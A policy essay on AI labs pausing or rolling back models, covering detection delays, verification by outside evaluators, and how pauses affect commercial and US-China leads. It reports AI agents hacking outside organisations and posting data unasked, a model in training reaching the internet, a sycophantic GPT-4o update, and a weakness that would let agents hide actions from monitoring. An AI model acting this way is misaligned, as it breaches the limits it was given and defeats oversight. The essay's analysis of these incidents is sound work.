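A lab can't halt on a warning sign that it hasn't seen, and in 2026 the labs often saw theirs late.

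| Incident | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected it and made it public on 16 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health portal, 18 June | OpenAI's review of its models' past activity | 54 days to discovery, 84 until it told the government |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies, May | Google disclosed it after the Wall Street Journal asked | About four months to disclosure |
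| Anthropic's models hack three organisations, from April | Anthropic's review of 141,000 test runs | Three to four months to disclosure for the earliest |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet, 20 September | OpenAI's own monitoring | About 15 minutes to discovery, five days to disclosure |

The Australian case shows that an incident may barely stand out at the time. The agent, looking for information on public spending on medicines, opened private files as well as public ones. The Australian authorities said no individual's personal data was involved. OpenAI found the incident on 11 August only because it had begun reviewing its models' past activity, and it told the government on 10 September.

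OpenAI's agents did similar things elsewhere that summer. Condon reports that some obtained access keys for government data at the US Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. Others took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, though nobody had asked them to. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

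These delays matter for how long waiting periods should be. If a new model did on its first day what the agent did in Australia, and the lab took as long to notice, a 14-day period would have ended 40 days before anyone knew. A 60-day period would have left less than a week to act, and a 90-day period about five weeks. Evaluators looking for trouble should find it sooner than a lab that wasn't. Even so, the comparison favours Amodei's proposal for the law over the rule his own company adopted.

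Detection took 15 minutes in September, a great improvement. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after July, which suggests that much of the earlier delay came from too little monitoring. But the stronger monitoring still missed or underrated other cases, so the fastest detection may not be typical.

### If the only developer were also the authority

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion because it was the victim. It would presumably have noticed an intrusion by an international project's model just as quickly, but it might have responded differently. In July it was free to announce the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. A company that suspected a project owned by its own government might instead report the break-in privately to officials, who could then classify it.

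Other discoveries depended on there being several labs. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins nine days after OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face. One lab's embarrassment probably made it easier and more urgent for others to search their own records. Google made its disclosure only after a newspaper asked. Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into the Department of Education's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. A secretive project with no rivals would have had no other lab's example to follow, and the newspaper and Transluce would have found it much harder to investigate.

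A government project would have some advantages. Intelligence agencies are good at tracing intrusions and might have identified the attacker sooner than OpenAI did. A project whose data centres had no link to the outside would also have fewer break-ins, but it would lose the warnings that outside victims provide. If a model tried to escape and failed, the only evidence would be in the project's own records, and somebody inside would have to read them and admit what they meant.

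The consultants of 1946 wanted warnings that did not depend on anyone's account of their own motives. The victims of these break-ins provided something close to that. Whether an international project kept this safeguard would depend on its secrecy rules, especially on whether they let outsiders report an incident to an inspector who did not work for the project.

### Going back to an earlier model

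The labs made most of these halts before releasing the model. Rolling back a released model is harder because people are already using it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and restored the previous version in about a day. In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its quantitative tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. Much like NASA with the O-rings, OpenAI gave less weight to experts' unease than to numbers that did not measure what worried them.

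That rollback was easy because the update was a few days old, the earlier version still existed, and nobody had built anything on the difference between them. Removing a model that users were attached to was harder. In August of the same year, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users objected, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

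OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because of a warning sign, so it had little reason to hold out against the protests. A lab with evidence of misalignment should be firmer, but it would face the same protests and might be unable to publish its evidence. A model that is good at pleasing people will also have the most defenders.

Users who disliked either change could also go to another company. That hurts the lab, but it makes a rollback easier for everyone else. If a hospital or bank that relies on a suspect model has prepared to move its work to a rival's, the lab can withdraw the model without shutting down the customer's systems. OpenAI itself argues in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that competition "gives people choice".

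Customers of an international project would have no equally capable model to switch to, at least among its members. They could fall back on smaller models, which the Intelsat for AGI draft would let other companies build, or on the project's previous model. The previous model might be no safer if the fault came from a training method used for both of the project's models. The governments would then have to choose between keeping a model they distrusted and interrupting services used by millions of people, with their own ministries among the customers asking them to keep it running.

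Having several suppliers is only a partial answer. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations in 2026, so a customer who switched suppliers because of a model's conduct might have found much the same conduct elsewhere. A single project could also prepare for a rollback by keeping an older model working and making important customers practise using it, though someone would have to pay for this every year, even when nothing went wrong.

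### Pauses that nobody outside can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its November pause had happened. Outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and will not see pretraining begin.

Besides Amodei's word, there is some evidence for the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It said that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company that lies in a prospectus can face legal action, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus said the delay was to protect the weights from theft, and Amodei's essay a month later added alignment as a second reason. Both may be true, but the prospectus makes the delay look more like a security project than a response to doubts about the model.

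OpenAI's pauses are no easier to follow. Condon dates the first one to July, whereas OpenAI announced it in August. Exame noted that OpenAI announced the September pause without saying how long it would last or which other models it covered. Training resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. The public learned of the restart 22 days late, a delay at least twice as long as the pause itself.

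This is a serious weakness if labs are to make their halts conditional on each other's. A rival matching OpenAI's October pause could have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed work.

Outsiders can't easily judge motives either. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances compel it to in ways that aren't obvious. A lab short of chips or behind schedule could describe an ordinary delay as a precaution, and the public would see the same announcement as if the precaution were real. There is no sign that Anthropic did this.

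The 14-day rule is the hardest to check. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, which may use the new model at once, and what counts as capabilities work, which may not. Much research could count as either. Teaching a model to follow complicated instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

### What embedded evaluators could change

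Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from METR, SecureBio (which works on biological risks) and the consulting firm Accenture. They could answer several of these complaints fairly simply. They could see the training schedule before a delay and confirm that the date had moved, and check which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days to judge whether they were really safety work. They could also announce the end of a pause on the day it ended, if the lab let them.

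Outside experts find things that labs miss. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Finding such a weakness is especially useful to a lab that depends on monitoring to notice warning signs.

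Invited experts can't always confirm a lab's claims or publish their evidence. In the same review, OpenAI told the experts that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not been able to confirm this when they published their findings on 22 October. Anthropic let METR work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a weakness help attackers and details of training help rivals. But it means readers have to trust the summary of an evaluator that must stay on good terms with the lab to be invited back.

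Evaluators would be more useful if they had the right to publish a few facts without the lab's permission: what had stopped, when it stopped and restarted, and whether the lab had met the condition it set. None of these facts would reveal how a model was trained. An international project would need the same arrangement, with evaluators whom neither its directors nor its largest shareholder could dismiss.

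## What a pause costs the lab that makes it

When an evaluator confirms that a lab has stopped, the lab's rivals also learn that they have a chance to catch up. Fear of losing ground to rivals is the main reason labs give for not stopping alone, but until 2026 there was almost no data to test that fear. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run provides some evidence, though most of the figures that look like losses from the delay have other explanations.

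### Google's gains in November

Google's last Gemini 4 release during the delay was Neon, on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 61 points on the company's index of AI models, which put it third behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had placed Astra second the day before, so Fable 5.2 was still first. Neon had passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 59 according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*.

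Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* also claims first place on a separate Artificial Analysis index for coding agents, about one point ahead of Anthropic's two models. The price gap is much larger, with Neon costing $6.86 per task on that index, Opus 5.5 $12.61 and Fable 5.2 $15.47.

Customers' spending changed more than the rankings did. On Sunday 29 November, users of OpenRouter, a platform where developers can choose among several hundred models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Google took 51.5% of the two companies' combined total, up more than ten percentage points in a week, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). Its share a month earlier was only about a quarter, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

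That is a big swing, but OpenRouter's users can probably switch models more easily than most customers, and Sunday is an odd day to measure. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing that businesses on Ramp did only 6.3% of their weekly AI use on Sundays in the third quarter, when an even spread would give 14.3%. Anthropic still had 55% of large companies' spending on direct access to AI models and Google had 9%, according to figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Zonebourse quotes.

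Anthropic can't assume those companies will keep spending either. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, Freedom Bunker reports, so many customers could cut their spending without waiting for a subscription to end.

But the pretraining delay is very unlikely to have caused the November swing. Anthropic had planned to start the run that month. Pretraining takes weeks or months, and further training and testing follow, so customers would not have had the new model by the end of November even without the delay. Amodei also announced the delay the day after that Sunday, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before. OpenRouter's head of insights attributed the swing to Gemini's skill at difficult coding tasks and, to a lesser extent, price.

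Anthropic may have lost some customers through its separate decision to hold back newer models, though nobody has published a figure. Any customers it loses because of the pretraining delay should leave in 2027, when rivals may have a new model on sale and Anthropic may not.

### Earlier halts

OpenAI's pauses did no obvious damage to its business. According to Freedom Bunker, the company told investors that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter. That quarter included the August pause and most of the September one. The share of firms on Ramp that paid OpenAI was 40.6% in October, the same as a year earlier. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but had its successor on the market by 17 November. It might have grown faster without the pauses, but the effect of losing a few weeks is hard to detect when a company is growing that quickly.

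A longer halt seems to have set Anthropic back further. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, as Tech Trenches quotes him. He knows the company's plans better than any outsider, but he has an interest in making its caution look like a large sacrifice.

Amodei thinks caution has commercial benefits too. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the lost lead the recruiting benefit makes up for.

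### What the share price can tell us

The October prospectus in which Anthropic disclosed the delay also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is weak evidence, because companies list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning also doesn't mean that the delay had already harmed the company.

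On 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement, the shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45, WPXI reports. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to news of the pause. Other things also happened that day, so the rise is not clear evidence that investors reward safety.

The most important was that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of the delay. The price had also started rising earlier. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports a rise of about 11% on the Friday and more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article for German investors, also mentions rumours of strong November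 sales and reports of a coming announcement about encryption.

So the announcement didn't cause a panic. But the index funds' buying could have hidden a modest loss of confidence, and investors who had read the prospectus already knew about most of the delay.

They also had little reason to worry about current sales. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* reports unaudited third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion for Anthropic, which is about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a training run doesn't affect this income, because the existing models stay on sale. Withdrawing those models would put it at risk immediately. We therefore can't infer much about the cost of a rollback from the market's calm or OpenAI's growth.

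### Stopping one run and stopping research

Besides affecting customers and investors, a pause changes how soon the lab reaches more powerful AI, and we have to rely on models to estimate that change. The AI Futures Project simulates AI progress to estimate how long a given measure would delay certain capabilities. It reports the median of a wide range of possible delays.

The median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay, with research continuing, sets the lab back only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but the lab still makes up about 95% of the six weeks.

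This is probably because a training run is only one part of a lab's work. During the pause, researchers can test new methods, perhaps using some of the chips set aside for the run, and keep improving existing models. The run then starts in January with better methods than it would have had in November. If the lab also stopped research, it would start in January with what it knew in November and lose the whole six weeks.

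Amodei called the six weeks "substantial", which needn't contradict the estimate of two or three days. Customers may get the new model several weeks late even if Anthropic's research is only a few days behind. The late release matters more to a lab worried about sales, while anyone hoping that a pause will postpone dangerous AI shouldgive more weight to the research delay, which is small. Anthropic may still gain more from the pause than those few days, because it is using the time to protect its models from theft and to work on alignment.

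A waiting period has a larger effect, because it slows research itself. The AI Futures Project estimates the delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research and development, and to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which comes later and could automate nearly all white-collar work. If a lab kept a 14-day waiting period throughout, it would reach the first about two weeks later and the second about four weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

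The delays add up from one model to the next. Suppose that each new model lets a lab do research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, but the lab has to wait 14 days before using it. In those 14 days, the lab does work with the older model that would have taken 9.3 days with the new one, so it loses 4.7 days. After three such models it has lost 14 days, and after six it has lost 28. The AI Futures Project's simulation is much more detailed, but there too the lab is late to start using each new model to build the next.

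The factor of 1.5 is probably too high for today's models. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that around 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI. On those figures, a whole year's progress in AI assistance had made the work roughly 1.7 times as fast. METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times.

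The same arithmetic applies to a halt on a warning sign. Suppose a lab distrusts its newest model, bars it from research for 90 days, and continues with the previous one. It does 60 days' worth of work in that time, so it falls 30 days behind. The delay can therefore be much shorter than the halt, provided the lab still trusts the older model.

The 60-to-90-day estimate is based on assumptions that Lifland describes as generous, namely that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab could make many small improvements and use each one immediately. All these figures also depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research. If AI helps only modestly, a waiting period will set a lab back less but also delay dangerous AI by less.

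### Spending a three-month lead

If a lab that is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival slows down alone, and the rival's speed doesn't change, the lead shrinks as follows. These figures use the AI Futures Project's medians for everything except the complete stop.

| What the leading lab does | Time lost | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stops all work for six weeks | 42 days | 48 days |
| Puts off one pretraining run for six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 87 to 88 days |
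| Keeps a 14-day waiting period until the first milestone | About 14 days | About 76 days |
| Keeps it until the second milestone | About 28 days | About 62 days |
| Keeps a 60-to-90-day waiting period until the first milestone | About 60 days | About 30 days |
| Keeps it until the second milestone | 105 to 150 days | None (15 to 60 days behind) |

On these figures, a lab can accept Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule without losing first place, but it would lose the lead if it alone adopted the longer waiting period. This is perhaps why Anthropic adopted 14 days itself and wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone.

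The lab could also stop completely for six weeks and keep its lead, but a second stop of that length would leave it less than a week ahead. The first false alarm uses up time that the lab may never need, but later ones do more harm because they may let a rival take the lead. A lab that has already stopped once will probably want stronger evidence before it stops again.

The table doesn't account for rivals learning from the leading lab's models. If the leader pauses, rivals will have no new models from it to learn from and may slow down too, which could help the leader. This effect matters most for the argument about China.

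### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea of an American pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Competition with China would rule out any pause only if China carried on while the United States stopped, and gained enough to take the lead. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

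The first figure is based mainly on work by the research group Epoch, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch compares public release dates, but American labs often keep their best models inside the company for months, so ChinaTalk suspects that the real lead is about two months longer.

The second figure is based on computing power. The think tank IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as Chinese labs, even counting what they rent abroad. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. The remaining 6.5 months roughly match the gap Epoch observes.

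Chinese labs can also follow American labs by copying methods the American labs have shown to work, buying training data and practice environments more cheaply a few months later, or stealing secrets. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader.

If that is right, the effect on the American lead would depend heavily on the kind of halt. An American lab that holds back a finished model gives Chinese labs less to learn from. If following American releases saves them six months, and American labs delay every release by six months, the gap in capability may hardly change, and might even widen. Chinese companies could still win customers during the delay, because the public would be comparing older American models with new Chinese ones.

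Limits on computing power would shrink the lead. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American labs cut their computing power by half, their lead would eventually fall from 13 months to 9.75. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation would leave them a little over three months ahead. If they cut their computing power to a quarter, the same subtraction would leave no lead. The calculation is crude, but it fits ChinaTalk's view that such limits would remove a chunk of the lead without necessarily eliminating it.

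A complete stop uses up the lead fastest. Chinese labs would probably catch up in six to seven months if they could go on learning from models already released, and in 13 to 14 months if they could learn nothing from them. The actual time would fall between the two, because American labs can't take back what others have already copied. Even if the lead were only six to seven months, a six-week nationwide stop would use up about a fifth of it.

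### Reasons to doubt the estimates

IFP had little evidence on the value of distillation. It relied partly on what the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about distilling its R1 model, and distillation may matter more or less for newer systems. Chinese labs might also use their chips more efficiently and so depend less on American work. ChinaTalk doubts this because labs with more chips can run more experiments, and efficient methods invented in China spread to American labs too.

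American labs are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow even without delayed releases, but delaying them would then deprive Chinese labs of less. The reduction may not last, because resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and even when a lab hides a model's reasoning, customers can still see much of what the model does when it writes and tests code.

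An average lead may also hide a smaller gap in the most dangerous skills. ChinaTalk thinks coding by AI agents is where China has learned most from American models and is closest to the United States. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. The same skills help a model hack other systems and build its successor. A country seven months behind overall might be much closer in the abilities that would justify a halt.

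China's intentions are harder to judge than its models' capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, Bessent may be wrongly inferring that China is racing because the United States is. But China's position could change, and an American pause might tempt its leaders to try to take the lead.

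Rendall and colleagues also dispute that everything depends on staying ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already raised the danger to the winner, and Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might race and lose, or provoke a war by racing. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, being overtaken for a few months would be bad for the United States but not necessarily fatal.

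Bessent's claim is therefore overstated as an argument against a halt of several weeks, though it is a much better argument against an American stop with no end date. It also does little to explain why a single lab hesitates to pause. The lab's nearest rivals are American and only a few months behind, so if it stopped alone, one of them would overtake it well before a Chinese lab caught up.

### Months of lead and years of work

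Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, even with AI helping on safety research, and none of these leads is close to that long. If "many" meant only three years, a seven-month lead would cover about a fifth of the slowdown, and a 14-month lead would cover less than two-fifths. The longest delay in the AI Futures Project's estimates, five months, would cover about a seventh.

The extra year or two that Amodei thinks is needed comes closer to fitting within the lead. The larger estimate of the lead would cover one year but not two, and only if Chinese labs stopped learning from American work. If he is roughly right about the time required, cutting off distillation could help more than almost anything a single lab can do by pausing.

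A short halt can still be useful if it has a limited purpose. In six weeks a lab may be able to find out why a model escaped and fix the monitoring that missed the escape, but it is unlikely to learn how to align a superintelligence.

### Costs that an international project would keep

A single project would avoid most of the losses that worry Anthropic, because no rival among its members could overtake it or win its customers. If China stayed out, however, a complete stop would use up the project's lead as quickly as it would an American one. Tight secrecy could lengthen that lead by giving outsiders less to copy. The Intelsat for AGI draft could shorten it by offering non-member states access to some of the project's models, because those states could train their own models on the answers unless the project limited what they could see.

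The project would also keep paying for staff and data centres during a halt, and its members would wait longer for their profits. Several governments would share these costs, which would make them easier to bear but wouldn't reduce the total.

A halt also delays the benefits of AI, and a halt by a single project may delay them more than a halt by one of several competing labs. Amodei expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and science and to reduce poverty. When Anthropic held back Mythos, people could use other companies' models, so part of what Anthropic lost went to its rivals without harming the public. If the only project stopped, everyone in the member countries would have to wait for these benefits.

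The loss would depend on what stopped and for how long. During a brief halt in training, laboratories and hospitals could keep using existing models and would only wait longer for better ones. If the halt lasted many years, some people who are ill today would die before new treatments reached them. A government that ordered such a halt would have to justify those deaths to the families with evidence that might still be in dispute.
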